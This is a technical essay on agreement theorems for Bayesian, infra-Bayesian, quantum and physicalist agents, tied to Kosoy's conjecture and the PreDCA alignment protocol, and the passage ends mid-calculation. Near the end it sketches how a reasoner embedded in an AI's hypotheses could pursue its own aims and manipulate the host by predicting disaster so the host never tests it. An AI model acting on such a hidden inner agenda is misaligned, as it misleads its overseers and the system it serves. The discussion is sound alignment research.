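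Some of those members may assign zero probability to what the agent later learns. This happens, for example, when an agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about a program's output and then sees the output. Carvajal and Correia-da-Silva's assumptions rule this out, but it seems harmless for convex sets, because a cell to which the shared prior assigns zero probability contributes nothing to the average, and the rest of the proof still holds.

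So infra-Bayesians who conditioned in this way could be guaranteed to have overlapping beliefs, provided that their cells covered the same states. The guarantee would be weak, since an interval from 0 to 1 overlaps with every other belief. And Alice's and Bobcat's cells don't cover the same states if the simulators might use a crude Alice.

Infra-Bayesian agents don't condition in this way, however. They choose a policy in advance, and this would have saved Ben from his mistake with the ticket. Before he hears the answer, he can compare four policies:

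| Policy | Expected gain for bias *p* | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Buy whatever the answer | 10 cents | 10 cents |
| Never buy | 0 | 0 |
| Buy only after a match | 50*p* − 20 cents | −20 cents |
| Buy only if there is no match | 30 − 50*p* cents | −20 cents |

The best policy is to buy whatever the answer is, so Ben behaves exactly as Ann does, with no visible sign of disagreement. To stick to this policy after hearing the answer, he must consider what he would have gained had the answer been different, which is why the infra-Bayesian update rule depends on the agent's utilities. This suggests that the matching coins are a counterexample to an agreement theorem for one updating rule but not to Kosoy's conjecture.

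### Measurements that disturb each other

Quantum theory creates a different problem for robots in our universe. Even when two robots start from the same quantum state, that state doesn't give joint probabilities for everything they might measure.

Besides their agreement theorem for the commuting case, García Díaz and colleagues constructed a case where not everything commutes and the theorem fails. The estimates in it are *common certainty*: each agent gives probability 1 to the other's estimate, probability 1 to the other's being certain of hers, and so on. Alice, Bob and a third laboratory that neither can enter each hold a particle. The shared state is a superposition of three equally weighted parts:

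| Part | Alice would read | Bob would read | Third particle |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Alice and Bob are estimating the probability that her particle and the third one are together in an equal superposition of the first two parts. If Bob reads 0, he rules out the third part and leaves the superposition of the other two intact, so he puts the probability at 1. If Alice reads 0 or 1, her measurement picks out one part and destroys the superposition, so she puts it at 1/2. She is certain that Bob read 0, and he is certain that she read 0 or 1, so their estimates of 1/2 and 1 are common certainty. This happens with probability 2/3.

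Alice and Bob may not be disagreeing about the same fact, since Alice's estimate takes her own measurement into account and Bob's does not. García Díaz and colleagues show that once both results go into a classical record, which later measurements don't disturb, Bob's estimate falls to 1/2 and the theorem holds again. They conclude that Aumann's theorem holds in a quantum world because results are physically recorded. Two robots that store what they see in ordinary computer memory would make such records, so this exception may matter little for them.

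Quantum theory also limits how badly agents can disagree. According to another of the paper's theorems, there is no state with positive probability in which Alice is certain that the property holds and also certain that Bob is certain it doesn't. This is true whether or not the measurements commute.

When they do commute, small departures from the assumptions cause only small disagreements. If the agents have only common (1 − ε)-certainty, meaning that each gives probability at least 1 − ε at every level, then their estimates differ by at most 2ε. If they start from different states, their estimates differ by at most twice the distance between the states, divided by the probability of the outcomes in which the estimates are common certainty. For example, if the distance is 0.01 and the probability is 1/2, the estimates differ by at most 0.04. This second bound builds on Hellman's earlier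 bound for ordinary probabilities. Kosoy's condition of "similar" priors would need a result of this kind, but neither bound covers sets of distributions.

### Negative probabilities

Physicists also study hypothetical theories that allow stronger correlations than quantum theory. The only restriction on these *no-signalling* correlations is that nobody can send a message by choosing what to measure. A common prior can describe them if some states are allowed negative probabilities, as long as everything an agent can observe has a probability between 0 and 1.

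Brandenburger, Contreras-Tejada and colleagues, in *Agreement and Disagreement in a Non-Classical World*, give an example with four states, whose prior probabilities are 1/4, 1/2, −1/4 and 1/2. Alice's cells are {1} and {2, 3, 4}, Bob's are {1, 2, 3} and {4}, and the event is {1, 3, 4}. If the state is 1, Alice knows it and gives the event probability 1. In Bob's cell, states 1 and 3 cancel out, so he gives the event

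$$\frac{\frac14 - \frac14}{\frac14 + \frac12 - \frac14} = 0.$$

Alice is certain that the event occurred and knows that Bob is certain it didn't. Quantum theory rules out this kind of disagreement.

Aumann's theorem still holds with negative probabilities if the posteriors are common knowledge. The proof only adds up cells, which works with negative numbers as long as the agents never have to divide by zero. The theorem can fail if common certainty replaces common knowledge, as Brandenburger and colleagues show with a six-state example. With ordinary probabilities, the theorem survives this replacement because whatever lies outside an event of probability 1 has probability 0, and so does every part of it. With negative probabilities, the parts can have large probabilities that cancel out. Brandenburger and colleagues also prove that common certainty is enough if the agents could tell each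 other about it, even if they never do.

### What an updating rule has to preserve

Leifer and Duarte (2026), in *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, argue that agreeing to disagree is impossible in quantum theory and in every generalised probability theory, a class that includes the no-signalling theories. They keep Aumann's states and partitions and require common knowledge, but their agents assign quantum states, or their more general counterparts, instead of probabilities.

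Almost every line of Aumann's proof then still works, because the proof requires only that what an agent assigns to separate cells add up to what it assigns to their union, and that its possible posteriors, weighted by how likely they are, average to its prior. The second requirement is the *reflection principle*.

The conflict with the 1/2-against-1 example comes from the choice of updating rule. For ordinary probabilities, conditioning satisfies both the reflection principle and *evidential certainty*, which requires an agent to be certain of what it has learned. No quantum rule can always satisfy both. Suppose a particle is in an equal superposition of 0 and 1, and someone measures which it is. Evidential certainty requires the updated state to be definitely 0 or definitely 1. But no average of those two states equals the original superposition, so this update violates reflection, which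 can be satisfied here only by leaving the state unchanged.

García Díaz and colleagues use the standard rule for measured systems, which preserves evidential certainty. Leifer and Duarte prefer a rule that preserves reflection. They concede that their rule doesn't describe a system after a direct measurement, but it does apply when an agent learns about a distant particle by measuring one correlated with it. They criticise earlier work that used the standard rule, arguing that a measurement that disturbs the system is an intervention and not just an update of knowledge. They point out that agreement would also fail in a classical world if looking at a system shuffled the states within the observer's cell. This objection seems right for an agreement theorem meant to be about knowledge, but it doesn't help a robot that can only learn about something by disturbing it.

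Their first requirement also explains what goes wrong with the matching coins, because sets of distributions don't satisfy it. In Ben's set, the probability of "heads on X and a match" ranges from 0 to 1/2, and so does the probability of "heads on X and no match". If he could combine any number from the first range with any from the second, the probability of heads on X could be anywhere from 0 to 1. But in his set the two probabilities always add up to exactly 1/2.

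Ann's and Ben's commonly known posterior sets are equal if the prior set they share contains all such combinations, both for Ann's cells and for Ben's. For every number in an agent's posterior set, the shared set then contains a prior that gives this number in all of the agent's cells, and therefore in *M* as a whole. Each agent's posterior set is then the set of probabilities that the shared priors give conditional on *M*, so the two posterior sets are equal. But in the coin example, Ann would have to give up her belief that X is fair, since the enlarged set allows any probability of heads. Kosoy and Appel's theory doesn't require hypotheses to contain all these combinations.

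### A physicalist's quantum universe

*Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* works out the quantum hypothesis that Kosoy sketched on AXRP. This hypothesis leaves the correlations between observables open. In the paper's simplified model, an agent consists of a policy and a memory tape. For each policy the agent might follow, every observable has the probabilities given by the Born rule, the standard rule for calculating probabilities in quantum mechanics.

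The result is a form of many-worlds interpretation, since the universe may run several versions of the agent that have seen different things. It doesn't match the Born rule's probabilities exactly, but it comes close at the extremes. The upper probability that no version of the agent makes an observation is close to 1 if the Born rule makes that observation very unlikely, and close to 0 if it makes it very likely.

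If the correlations are left open, the problem with the matching coins recurs. Take two observables that each give heads half the time. Since the hypothesis allows any correlation between them, the probability of heads on one, given the result of the other, can be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that conditioned every member of its belief would therefore lose its precise probability of 1/2 for one observable just by observing the other. A joint measurement of the two, where quantum theory allows one, counts as a separate observable with the usual correlations, but the hypothesis doesn't tie its result to the results of the two individual observables. So dilation would be a routine problem for quantum physicalists if they updated by conditioning every member.

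The many-worlds feature also means that Alice and Bobcat could meet Kosoy's first condition, that they live in the same physical universe, and still have good reason to disagree about the result of a measurement. A single universe could run Alice's program with a memory of one result and Bobcat's with a memory of the opposite result. Only the requirement that each can see what the other sees would exclude this case.

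## What sharing a utility function adds

Even when two agents' beliefs are hard to compare, we can often compare what they do. In the 1980s, Jonathan Cave and Michael Bacharach independently extended Aumann's theorem from probabilities to actions. Unlike in Aumann's theorem, utilities matter here, because people with the same beliefs but different aims often act differently.

### Agreement on actions

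Cave and Bacharach replaced the posterior with a *decision function* $D$, which assigns an action to each event that could be an agent's information. Two agents are *like-minded* if they have the same decision function, so they would act alike if they had the same information. The theorem also assumes a *sure-thing principle*: if $D$ prescribes the same action for each of several events that don't overlap, it prescribes that action for their union. For example, someone who would take a taxi if she knew the bus was late, and also if she knew it was on time, should take one when she doesn't know.

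Tarbush (2011), in *Agreeing to disagree: a syntactic approach*, states the theorem for like-minded agents who have information partitions and whose decision functions obey the sure-thing principle. If it is common knowledge that one agent takes action $x$ and the other takes action $y$, then $x = y$.

The proof follows Aumann's, but without summing probabilities over cells. The meet cell $M$ is a union of Ann's cells, and $D$ prescribes $x$ in each of them, so $D(M) = x$. It is also a union of Ben's cells, and $D$ prescribes $y$ in each of those, so $D(M) = y$ and therefore $x = y$. Aumann's theorem is the special case where the action is announcing one's posterior for an event.

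Agents who maximise expected utility with the same prior and the same utility function meet these conditions, as long as they break ties in the same way. If $x$ is best in every cell, it is also best in $M$, because the expected utilities in $M$ are weighted averages of those in the cells. In the die example, Ann bet on "even" at a probability of 2/3 and Ben declined at 1/2, although they had the same utilities. This is consistent with the theorem because her bet wasn't common knowledge. If the die had shown 1, 2 or 3, she would have declined too.

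If their utilities differ, the theorem fails. Suppose Ann and Ben have no evidence about the weather and both give rain a probability of 1/2. Ann takes an umbrella because she hates getting wet, while Ben doesn't mind and leaves his at home. All of this can be common knowledge.

Agreement on actions doesn't guarantee agreement on probabilities. Suppose a ticket costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if an event occurs. Ann and Ben both start with a probability of 0.8. Ann's evidence moves her to 0.7 or 0.9, with equal chances, and Ben gets no evidence. It is common knowledge that both buy a ticket, but their probabilities differ. A finer set of actions can rule this out. If an agent names a number $n$ and receives $1 - (n - 1)^2$ if the event occurs and $1 - n^2$ if it doesn't, its best choice is its posterior, so two agents who name the same number have the same probability.

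### A coin in a box

Moses and Nachum objected in 1990 that the sure-thing principle refers to decisions nobody could face. Tarbush illustrates this with a coin in a box. Ann looks into the box, and Ben sees her looking but can't see the coin. Her cells are {heads} and {tails}, and their union is supposed to represent what she would know if she couldn't tell which side was up. But in both states, Ben knows that she knows which side is up. If her information were the union, she would therefore know that Ben knew she knew which side was up, even though she didn't know which side was up.

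As Tarbush says, nothing is formally wrong with Bacharach's result. The objection seems harmless for agents who maximise expected utility, because $D(M)$ is simply calculated with the prior, whether or not anybody could have $M$ as their information. It is more serious if $D$ is meant to cover any sensible way of deciding, since it's then unclear what would make an answer for $M$ correct.

Moses and Nachum's own fix lets decisions depend only on the relevant part of an agent's information, but it requires a sure-thing principle that also covers overlapping cases. The probabilities of events violate this principle. For example, if three states are equally likely, state 2 has probability 1/2 given {1, 2} and 1/2 given {2, 3}, but 1/3 given all three.

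Tarbush instead writes out what each agent knows in a formal language, and lets an agent's decisions depend only on what it knows about the world, not on what it knows about other agents' knowledge. This rules out, for example, a poker player who acts on what she thinks her opponent knows. The language must also be rich enough that whenever an agent's information differs between two states, there is a sentence that the agent knows to be true in one and false in the other. So whether the theorem applies depends partly on the language used to describe the states.

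Dov Samet's 2010 repair avoids both restrictions. Tarbush explains it in a companion paper, *Generalisation of Samet’s (2010) agreement theorem* (2011). Samet's *interpersonal* sure-thing principle says that if I know you are better informed than I am, whatever you know, and I know what you are doing, then I should do the same. He also assumes that there is a *dummy*, an agent who knows less than everybody else. If Ann's and Ben's actions are common knowledge, the dummy knows both actions and has to copy both, so the actions must be the same.

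Tarbush extended Samet's theorem to agents who may be certain of something false, and got a result he calls rather worrying. Suppose Ann is always certain that a claim is false, and Ben is always certain that it's true. On their own, they can agree to disagree. But if we add a dummy, a third person with no opinion on the claim, the theorem requires Ann and Ben to act alike. The trouble seems to arise because "better informed" now compares only what people are certain of. A false certainty therefore counts as information, and the dummy has to copy people who may be wrong.

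A dummy for Alice and Bobcat would also have to allow for a simulation that contains only a crude Alice, where there is no full Alice to copy.

### Same bets, different beliefs

Suppose Ann and Ben rank every possible bet on the weather in the same way. They may still give rain different probabilities.

| | Ann: rain | Ann: sun | Ben: rain | Ben: sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
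| Value of a dollar | 4 | 2 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Product | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If a bet pays $a$ dollars in rain and $b$ dollars in sun, Ann and Ben both value it at $2a + b$. Ann thinks rain is less likely than Ben does, but a dollar is worth more to her when it rains, perhaps because she then needs a taxi. Nobody could detect this difference from their choices between bets. They are like-minded about these bets and would stay so after any evidence about the weather, so Cave and Bacharach's theorem applies to them, but it doesn't resolve their disagreement about rain.

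The same can be done with any beliefs. If an agent has probabilities $p(s)$ and values a dollar at $u(s)$ in state $s$, we can choose any other probabilities $q(s)$ that are positive in the same states and set

$$v(s) = \frac{p(s)\,u(s)}{q(s)}.$$

An agent with $q$ and $v$ will then make the same choices. Economists call this the problem of *state-dependent utility*. Savage's theory avoids it by assuming that a prize is worth the same in every state. That assumption gives a unique probability for rain, here 2/3, but neither Ann nor Ben believes it.

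Aumann raised the problem with Savage in a letter in 1971. In his example, a man's wife needs a dangerous operation. The man may prefer a bet on her survival to a bet on a coin toss even if he thinks he is equally likely to win either, because money would mean little to him without her. Savage admitted that the difficulty was real. He suggested that we can still imagine any consequence in any state, even the wife in good health in a state where she has died. That seems difficult to imagine, and it's hard to see how we could learn from the man's choices how he values it.

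Other replies use evidence beyond ordinary bets. Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind proposed asking people what they would choose if they held certain stated probabilities. If Ann tells us how she would bet if rain had a probability of 0.8, we can work out what a dollar is worth to her in each state, and then infer her actual beliefs from her actual bets. This method relies on answers to questions about beliefs Ann doesn't have. Jacques Drèze considered agents who can influence which state occurs. What they would give up to make a state more likely is evidence of how much they value it.

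Physicalist agents have the same ambiguity, as Bobcat's choices showed. If the loss function can depend on which of two hypotheses is true, an engineer could halve the weight of one relative to the other and double the losses under it without changing the ranking of policies. Kosoy and Appel define a program's intelligence, relative to a prior and a loss function, by how unlikely a random policy would be to do at least as well. This measure depends only on how the policies rank, so it can't distinguish the original prior and loss function from the altered ones either.

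An engineer who can read an agent's code may find the prior and the loss function stored separately, and so can tell them apart. Nobody can do this with a human. An AI that has to infer both a person's beliefs and her desires from her behaviour will find many combinations that fit that behaviour equally well.

A shared utility function removes the ambiguity in inferring beliefs from preferences. If we know that a dollar is worth 4 in rain and 2 in sun to both Ann and Ben, then either of them who values a bet paying $a$ dollars in rain and $b$ dollars in sun at $2a + b$ must give rain a probability of 0.5. If the only evidence of an agent's beliefs is how it ranks policies, this is one reason for the fifth condition in Kosoy's conjecture, which is that the agents have similar utility functions.

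### Branches that did not happen

An ordinary Bayesian's beliefs don't depend on her utilities, even if nobody else can find out what those beliefs are. An infra-Bayesian agent's beliefs and utilities are more closely connected, because its rule for updating on evidence takes the utility function as an input.

In an earlier interview on AXRP, Kosoy explained why with the *counterfactual mugging* puzzle. A being that can predict what you will do tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the being asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the being gives you a million dollars, but only if you would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth $499,950 on average. But once you learn that the coin landed heads and forget about tails, paying just looks like losing $100. More generally, an agent that judges policies by their worst case may hedge between branches. If it forgets the branches it isn't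 in, as Ben did with the matching coins, it loses its reason to hedge.

Infra-Bayesian agents solve the problem by keeping track of what was at stake elsewhere. Suppose an agent learns that the state is in an event $Z$. Let $h(f, g)$ be the worst-case expected utility of getting $f$ in the states inside $Z$ and $g$ in the states outside it. Kosoy and Appel's rule gives $f$ the updated value

$$\frac{h(f, g) - h(0, g)}{h(1, g) - h(0, g)},$$

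where utilities run from 0 to 1. With a single prior, the contribution from $g$ cancels and the result is ordinary conditional expectation. With a set of priors, it generally doesn't cancel, because $g$ affects which prior is the worst case. One could set $g$ to 0, which would amount to not caring about what happens outside $Z$, but then the agent might abandon its plan. In *Proofs Section 2.3 (Updates, Decision Theory)*, which applies the rule to sequences of actions and observations, $g$ is the agent's own utility function.

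Here is a case with four states, E, F, s₁ and s₂. Ann and Ben share a set of priors that contains these two and all their mixtures:

| | E | F | s₁ | s₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prior | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second prior | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.5 |

Ann values s₁ at 1 and s₂ at 0, and Ben values them the other way round. Both learn that the state is E or F. Each can take a ticket worth 1 if the state is E, a ticket worth 1 if it is F, or a guaranteed payoff of 0.6. The next table gives the worst-case value of each option, first for an agent that plans ahead and then for one that conditions every prior and forgets s₁ and s₂.

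| Option | Ann, planning ahead | Ben, planning ahead | Either, after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket on E | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.1 |
| Ticket on F | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 for certain | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Ann takes the ticket on F and Ben takes the ticket on E. Whatever Ann does about the tickets, her expected utility is at least 0.5 under the first prior, because she has a 50% chance of s₁, and at most 0.5 under the second. The second prior is therefore always her worst case, so she chooses what does best under that prior. It gives E a probability of 0.05/0.5 given "E or F", so Ann bets as if E had a probability of 0.1. By the same reasoning, Ben bets as if E had a probability of 0.9.

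The agents started with the same set of priors, saw the same evidence and know everything about each other, including what the other wants. If they bet according to their updated beliefs, they have agreed to disagree.

By Kosoy and Appel's standard, Ann and Ben have different beliefs after updating. They treat two sets as the same belief if the sets give every payoff the same worst-case value. Ann's updated belief is therefore identical to a single distribution with 0.1 on E, and Ben's is identical to one with 0.9. So Ann and Ben aren't just hedging in different directions from the same beliefs, and the set they once shared can't be recovered from either updated belief.

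The disagreement shrinks as their utilities become more alike. If Ann valued s₁ at 0.55 and s₂ at 0.45, and Ben had these values reversed, their valuations of any payoff between 0 and 1 would differ by at most 0.1. So it makes sense that Kosoy's condition requires similar utilities rather than identical ones, although small differences may matter more when the observation was unlikely, because the rule then scales them up.

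Utilities can also change how much weight an agent gives to whole hypotheses. Suppose two hypotheses have equal prior weight. One gives $Z$ a probability of exactly 1/2, and the other leaves it completely open whether $Z$ happens. After observing $Z$, the agent multiplies each weight by $h(1, g) - h(0, g)$, which measures how much its conduct after $Z$ could matter, where $g$ is the utility it would have had without $Z$. This factor is 0.5 for the first hypothesis. For the second it is $g$, because the worst case is the smaller of the agent's utilities with and without $Z$. The second hypothesis's normalized weight is then 2/7 (about 29%) if $g = 0.2$, and 9/14 (about 64%) if $g = 0.9$.

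### Older rules with the same feature

*Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (1993), the source of Gilboa and Schmeidler's equivalent rule, describes updating entirely in terms of preferences. To compare two actions after learning $Z$, the agent supposes that both would give the same fixed outcome if $Z$ hadn't happened, and asks which action it would have preferred in advance. Different fixed outcomes produce different rules. For an important class of beliefs, using the best possible outcome gives maximum likelihood updating.

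Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff's *Updating Preferences with Multiple Priors* (2007) keeps ordinary sets of probability distributions. The agent discards some of its priors before conditioning the rest, and chooses which to discard so that its original plan remains the best. Ann planned to take the ticket on F. For the ticket to remain at least as good as a certain payoff of 0.6, she has to discard every prior that would give E a probability above 0.4 once she knows that the state is E or F. If the certain payoff were 0.8, she would have to discard every prior that would give E a probability above 0.2. So under this rule, her updated beliefs depend on her options as well as on what she wants.

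This dependence comes from sticking to a plan while judging it by its worst case. An agent could avoid the dependence by conditioning every prior, and Ann and Ben would then both take the 0.6. But by the standard they both started with, each would be replacing a plan whose worst case is 0.45 with one whose worst case is 0.3.

### Does this carry over to physicalists?

Physicalist agents don't use this update rule, because they choose whole policies in advance. If agreement means having the same beliefs about computations, two physicalist agents with the same prior agree from the start, whatever their utility functions. Kosoy's fifth condition would then be unnecessary, but the conjecture would not be about learning.

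The four-state example does seem to carry over to how physicalists act. Replacing utilities with losses turns the lowest expected utility into the highest expected loss but doesn't change the ranking of policies. So if the states correspond to different outputs of programs, and the universe is sure to run the agents' programs after "E or F", two physicalists with Ann's and Ben's aims would take the same tickets as Ann and Ben. Their aims will affect any beliefs we infer from their bets.

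### When a shared utility function is enough

If Ann and Ben both valued s₁ at 1 and s₂ at 0, their updated beliefs would be identical, because every input to the rule would be the same. It is harder to say whether sharing a utility function still leads to agreement when they have different evidence.

For agents that plan ahead, there's a simple argument that sharing a utility function sometimes makes them choose the same action. Suppose Ann and Ben have the same actions available and value policies in the same way, and it doesn't matter which of them acts. Suppose also that the meet has only one cell, so if it is common knowledge that Ann takes $x$ and Ben takes $y$, they take those actions in every state. Each could have planned to take the other's action in every state, but thought their own was at least as good. Since they value policies alike, the two plans must be tied. If different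 plans never tie, $x$ and $y$ are the same action.

This argument uses neither the sure-thing principle nor an average over cells, so it works for sets of priors and worst cases. It explains why Ann and Ben both bought the ticket on the first coin in the matching-coins example despite their very different conditioned beliefs.

But the argument fails if the meet has more than one cell. Take the four states and the two priors again, and suppose that s₁ and s₂ have no value in themselves, but an agent in either one guesses which it is in and gets 1 if it is right. Ann can tell s₁ from s₂ and Ben can't. They have the same utility function, and neither can randomise, because policies in Kosoy and Appel's theory are deterministic. If the state is E or F, both know exactly that, and it is common knowledge that they do.

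Ann would always have guessed correctly, so neither prior is worse for her than the other. Her best plan is to take the certain 0.6, which gives her 0.8 in the worst case, compared with 0.55 for either ticket. Ben must commit to one guess. If he plans to guess s₁, the second prior is his worst case, and the ticket on F gives him 0.45, compared with 0.3 for the certain payoff. If he plans to guess s₂, he does equally well with the ticket on E. Either way, he takes a ticket and Ann doesn't. If he could toss a coin to choose his guess, he would take the certain 0.6, as Ann does.

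Agents that plan for the worst case can share a set of priors, a utility function and all their information in the actual branch, and still knowingly act differently because of what one of them would have known in another branch. Kosoy's requirement that each agent can see what the other sees would rule this out if it also applies in those other branches.

### Whose happiness?

"The same utility function" can mean two things. Alice and Bobcat might each want their own happiness, or they might both want Alice to be happy. In the first case, one sentence describes both their aims, but they want different things, so if a lifeboat has one seat left, each of them wants it.

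Only the second sense helps with agreement. In the original four-state example, suppose that Ann wins a prize in s₁ and Ben wins it in s₂. If each cares only about winning, they have the utilities that led to 0.1 and 0.9. If both want Ann to win, both end up at 0.1.

A selfish physicalist's loss function refers to the agent's own source code, so two selfish robots with identical software have the same aim, which is for good things to happen to the program they both run. Under Kosoy and Appel's definition of selfish agents, when the universe runs a program on several different histories, only the best-off history counts. The two robots would then want at least one of them to do well, and neither would care which.

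Under the same definition, what a selfish agent seems to expect depends on its aims. Suppose the universe runs Alice's program on two inputs, a red room and a green room. Only the copy in the room she prefers counts, so she plans as if she were sure to find herself there. Kosoy and Appel noted that a selfish physicalist could be redescribed as a Cartesian agent with a peculiar prior. That prior would have to involve the agent's source code, and also its loss function if the universe might contain several copies of the agent. They called their definition of selfish loss somewhat arbitrary, so under another definition, an agent's apparent expectations might not depend on its aims.

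An impartial loss function doesn't have this problem. A physicalist loss function refers to computations, not to the agent's own observations and actions, which Kosoy and Appel count as an advantage for alignment. A person and a machine with different senses and limbs could therefore both minimise the same function. They still couldn't be like-minded in Cave and Bacharach's sense, because they have different actions to choose from.

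### Talking to someone with other aims

Different aims also affect what agents can learn from each other. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In the best-known version of their model, Ann knows a number $m$, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She sends Ben a message, and he chooses a number. Ben wants his number to be as close as possible to $m$, while Ann wants it as close as possible to $m + b$. Sending a message has no direct effect on either one's payoff, and Ben can't check whether it's true, so economists call this *cheap talk*.

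Suppose $b$ is 0.05. If Ben believed exact reports, Ann would always add 0.05 to the truth, so he can't take them at face value. But she can truthfully say which of several ranges $m$ falls in, if the ranges are wide enough that claiming a higher one would push Ben's choice too far up. At a boundary between two ranges, she has to be indifferent between the two messages. This requires each range to be wider than the one below it by $4b$, so there can be $N$ ranges only if

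$$2N(N-1)\,b < 1.$$

With $b = 0.05$, the most informative conversation has three messages:

| Ann's message | Range of $m$ | Ben's choice |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.133 | 0.067 |
| "Middle" | 0.133 to 0.467 | 0.3 |
| "High" | 0.467 to 1 | 0.733 |

If $b$ is 0.25 or more, only one range is possible, so Ann can't tell Ben anything he would have reason to believe. If $b$ is 0, she can tell him the exact number.

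Suppose $m$ is 0.5 and the question is whether it is above 0.6. Ann knows that it isn't, but Ben assigns a probability of 0.75 to its being above 0.6 after hearing "high". His posterior is common knowledge, but hers isn't, because for other values of $m$ in the same range she would be certain that it was above 0.6. Aumann's theorem therefore allows the disagreement. Ann and Ben have a common prior and are perfectly rational, but her posterior doesn't become common knowledge because Ben has no reason to believe a more precise report.

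If each agent can literally see what the other sees, neither has to rely on the other's word, so this is little reason for Kosoy's conjecture to require similar utilities. It matters more for a person whose only way to learn what a machine has observed is to read its reports.

### A condition that assumes its own conclusion

Kosoy pointed out a more basic problem with the fifth condition, that it might make the whole argument "a useless tautology". In her PreDCA protocol, the agreement theorem is supposed to guarantee that the AI correctly identifies the user and that user's aims. If the theorem applies only to agents with similar utility functions, it guarantees that the AI and the user will converge to the same utility function only if they do converge to it.

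A quantitative theorem might break this circle. Suppose the AI starts with a roughly correct idea of what Alice wants, and the resulting error in its beliefs is small enough that its next estimate of her aims is only half as far off. Repeating this would shrink the error toward zero. But if each round doubled the error, the AI's estimate would move further from Alice's aims. The four-state example, where similar utilities led to similar valuations, gives some hope that a small error about aims causes only a small error in beliefs. The step from beliefs back to aims is more doubtful, because an AI that knows Alice's beliefs only roughly may find that quite different aims explain her behaviour equally well.

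Kosoy suggested that the circle might be resolvable in our favour, vaguely as Löb's theorem resolves one in the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A program called FairBot reads the other player's source code and cooperates if it can prove that the other player will cooperate. When two FairBots meet, each one's cooperation depends on the other's, so it isn't obvious that either will cooperate.

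By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. Let P be the claim that both FairBots cooperate. If P is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates and will therefore cooperate itself, so P is true. The system can prove this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it can prove P, and both programs cooperate.

The circle in the agreement theorem has a different form. Let P now be the claim that the AI and its user end up with the same utility function. We have only "if P, then P", which is true of every claim and so can't establish P. Löb's theorem requires "if P is provable, then P". To make that true, someone would have to build the AI so that a proof that it will come to share its user's aims makes it share them, just as a proof of cooperation makes FairBot cooperate. Kosoy hasn't described such a mechanism, and the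 user, unlike the second FairBot, isn't a program that searches for proofs.

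## Physicalist reasoners inside other agents

Kosoy suggested that an AI and its user could share a utility function and still reach different conclusions about physics, because that reasoning might take place inside one of their hypotheses. She warned that the idea hadn't yet crystallized in her mind and that she might be confused. In the same discussion, she wrote that two physicalists with identical utility functions should agree.

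### A physicist among the hypotheses

A Cartesian agent's hypotheses are programs, and a program can run any computation before it outputs a prediction, so a hypothesis could itself be an agent. Kosoy suggested that a Cartesian agent can learn to be a physicalist this way, because one of its hypotheses is a physicalist agent whose utility function is something like maximising its own likelihood as a hypothesis. In this section, the outer agent is the *host* and the agent inside the hypothesis is the *inner reasoner*.

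An inner reasoner gains weight as any other hypothesis does, by assigning high probabilities to what the host later observes. Suppose the inner reasoner's program is 200 bits longer than a simpler rival, but it assigns each observation a probability of 0.9 where the rival assigns 0.6. Each observation then multiplies its weight relative to the rival by 1.5, which offsets the extra 200 bits after 342 observations.

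An inner physicalist also needs no bridge rule, because it can look for universes that run its own code on the data it has received. A universe that contains the host passes this test, since the host runs the inner reasoner on the host's own observations. This may be how an inner reasoner could offset the bits its program takes up, though Kosoy didn't spell this out. The search would take extra computing time instead.

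The host's computing time is limited, however, and it has to run the inner reasoner alongside its other hypotheses, so the inner reasoner must be computationally simpler than the host. If a host can do a billion steps between observations and divides them equally among a thousand hypotheses, each hypothesis gets a million steps. Kosoy called this a performance penalty.

She thought that people might do physics this way. Because the method is inefficient, we would use it only for questions that need it, such as what the laws of nature are, and use more direct models for everything else. That inefficiency might also explain why civilization took so long to start doing science properly, and why people resisted heliocentrism and the theory of evolution. This is speculation, and the history has other possible explanations, such as the lack of telescopes.

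An inner physicalist would protect the host from some simulation hypotheses, because it has no bridge rules for simulators to shorten, as simulators did with the Holy One's. But Kosoy worried that this might leave the host worse off, since it would now be giving weight to an agent with its own aims.

For example, an inner reasoner's likelihood is highest when the host's observations are easy to predict, so it would be very high if the host always faced a blank wall. Because the host chooses its actions partly based on the inner reasoner's predictions, the inner reasoner could predict that doing anything else would end in disaster, like the simulators who threaten an AI with something terrible, and the host would never test this prediction.

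### Two hosts watching one screen

Kosoy thought that inner physicalists in different hosts have different utility functions and, as far as she knew, could produce "egregious misalignment". She said she hadn't worked out detailed examples. The following one is only an illustration, adapted from the earlier four-state example of agents who plan for the worst case.

Alice and Bob are Cartesian robots with the same utility function. They both want a certain plant to stay alive. Each gives nearly all its weight to an inner reasoner. Both reasoners are physicalists with the same set of priors and the same information. Both robots' cameras face a screen that is about to turn red or blue, but one of the cameras may fail first. The set of priors contains the two in this table and all their mixtures.

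| State | Alice's next frame | Bob's next frame | First prior | Second prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | Red | Red | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| F | Blue | Blue | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| s₁ | Black | Red or blue, by a fair coin toss | 0.5 | 0 |
| s₂ | Red or blue, by a fair coin toss | Black | 0 | 0.5 |

Before the frame arrives, an announcement tells everyone whether a camera has failed and, if so, which one. Each inner reasoner wants to have given a high probability to its own host's next frame. Alice's inner reasoner therefore values s₁ at 1, because it can predict a black frame with certainty, and s₂ at 0.5, because no prediction of a fair coin flip does better than that. Bob's inner reasoner values s₁ at 0.5 and s₂ at 1.

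Suppose Alice's inner reasoner plans to give red a probability of $q$ if both cameras are working. Its expected likelihood under the two priors is

$$0.45q + 0.05(1-q) + 0.5 \cdot 1 = 0.55 + 0.4q,$$

$$0.05q + 0.45(1-q) + 0.5 \cdot 0.5 = 0.70 - 0.4q.$$

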